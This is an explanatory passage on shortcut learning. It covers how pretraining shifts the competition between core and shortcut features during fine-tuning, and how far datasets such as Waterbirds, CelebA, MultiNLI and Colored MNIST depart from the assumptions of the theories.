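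### What remains after pretraining?

Pretraining changes the initial weights but not how the gradient depends on the residual weights. Suppose that in the original two-path model, the core feature has an input of 0.5 and the shortcut has an input of 1, but pretraining has already enlarged the core path.

| Starting weight of the core path | Starting weight of the shortcut path | Core feature's final share of the output |
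|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 77% |

If pretraining strengthens the harder feature's path enough, that feature suppresses the shortcut, even though the shortcut still has the stronger input. Pretraining that strengthens the shortcut's path instead would make the suppression of the harder feature worse. The theories can therefore still describe how features compete during fine-tuning, but they must account for what the network learned beforehand.

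Some theories apply better than others to pretrained networks. Saddle-to-saddle learning assumes near-zero initial weights, so it doesn't describe the start of training from a pretrained network. The maximum-margin theory for linear models applies directly if researchers train only a new output layer with unpenalized logistic loss, because the hidden activations are fixed inputs. A new output layer that starts at zero gives every example an initial residual weight of one half. If researchers keep a language model's existing output layer, the initial residual weights vary widely, depending on how well the model already predicts each word.

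Kirichenko and colleagues' results for ordinary training are consistent with this. Pretraining on ImageNet raised worst-group accuracy by 68 points on Waterbirds but by only 7 on CelebA. ImageNet includes many kinds of birds but has no categories for hair colour, so pretraining probably taught the network more about the core feature in Waterbirds than about the one in CelebA. Pretraining doesn't remove the effect of availability, since the changes Hermann and colleagues made to birds and backgrounds also affected a pretrained network.

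In language models, the head start can depend on details of the training data. *Position* describes experiments in which the grammatical complexity of the training sentences determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. It also reports that different random seeds can lead models to generalize differently when they are close to acquiring an ability. Two pretrained models with similar overall accuracy could therefore give different features a head start in fine-tuning.

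The optimizer's influence may continue through fine-tuning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* cites a 2026 study in which GPT-2, a small language model, memorized more when researchers trained and fine-tuned it with Muon than with Adam or SGD. But memorizing more doesn't by itself show that the model relied more on a shortcut.

### How closely do natural datasets match the models?

Many of the theories assume that the shortcut matches the label almost perfectly. The group counts that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues published in 2019 show how far common benchmarks depart from this assumption. The table uses three shortcut rules: a water background means a waterbird, a woman has blond hair, and a negation word means that one sentence contradicts the other.

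| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Shortcut rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) | 5% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) | 45% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (0.7%) | 30% |

A dataset can have a very small group without having a nearly perfect shortcut. Only Waterbirds, where researchers set the correlation themselves, comes close to the theoretical models. Even there, the shortcut fails on 5 percent of examples, far more than the one in 2,001 that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' theorem on model size allows.

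On CelebA, most women don't have blond hair, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everyone. If the two hair colours are given equal weight, gender does help predict hair colour, but the prediction is still wrong 29 percent of the time. By the earlier factor of 4q(1 − q), that would slow the learning of the core feature by a factor of only about 1.2. The low accuracy on blond men therefore probably has other causes too, including the small number of blond people in the dataset.

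In MultiNLI, only 7 percent of examples contain a negation word, but 76 percent of those are contradictions. Negation is therefore a fairly reliable shortcut with low coverage, more like the rare feature in the 2018 theorem than the dominant one. The theorem predicts that a common feature should suppress a rare one, so it doesn't by itself explain why a network would rely on negation.

The maximum-margin account also needs separable classes. Large networks often meet this condition because they can fit every training example, though they may do so by memorizing some of them. The XOR theorem and several others make the stronger assumption that the core feature predicts every label. Shortcut bias doesn't require this, since it also appeared in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, where both features sometimes predicted the wrong label. In their tests of network depth, however, the shortcut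 was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, which is further from practice than the fourfold difference in area in their image experiment.

Most theories also allow only two features, and some assume that separate units compute them. The game-theory paper tested the assumption of separate units by retraining the output layer of a Colored MNIST network with a penalty that favours using few units. Of 32 hidden units, the new layer used three for the digit and a different one for colour. This is weak evidence of separation, because three units and one unit chosen at random would also have no overlap 91 percent of the time. Separation can fail in photographs, as it did in the network that used the same units for skin lesions and coloured patches.

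A weaker form of the assumption that inputs are uncorrelated has some support. The theory of deep linear networks can allow unequal variances if the directions in which inputs vary are also the directions that predict the outputs. Vasudeva and colleagues cite measurements showing that this condition approximately holds for MNIST and CIFAR. But those measurements concern ordinary class labels, not two correlated features that predict the same label.

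Correlation also makes it hard to measure how strong each feature is. The game-theory paper reports that colour explains 25.4 percent of the pixel variance in its Colored MNIST data and digit class explains 16.6 percent. But colour and digit class agree in 90 percent of images, a correlation of 0.8, so grouping images by digit class also largely groups them by colour. Through colour alone, digit class would explain 0.8² × 25.4, or 16.3 percent, of the variance. Almost none of the reported 16.6 percent therefore comes from shape, and the shape signal is much weaker relative to colour than the reported figures suggest.
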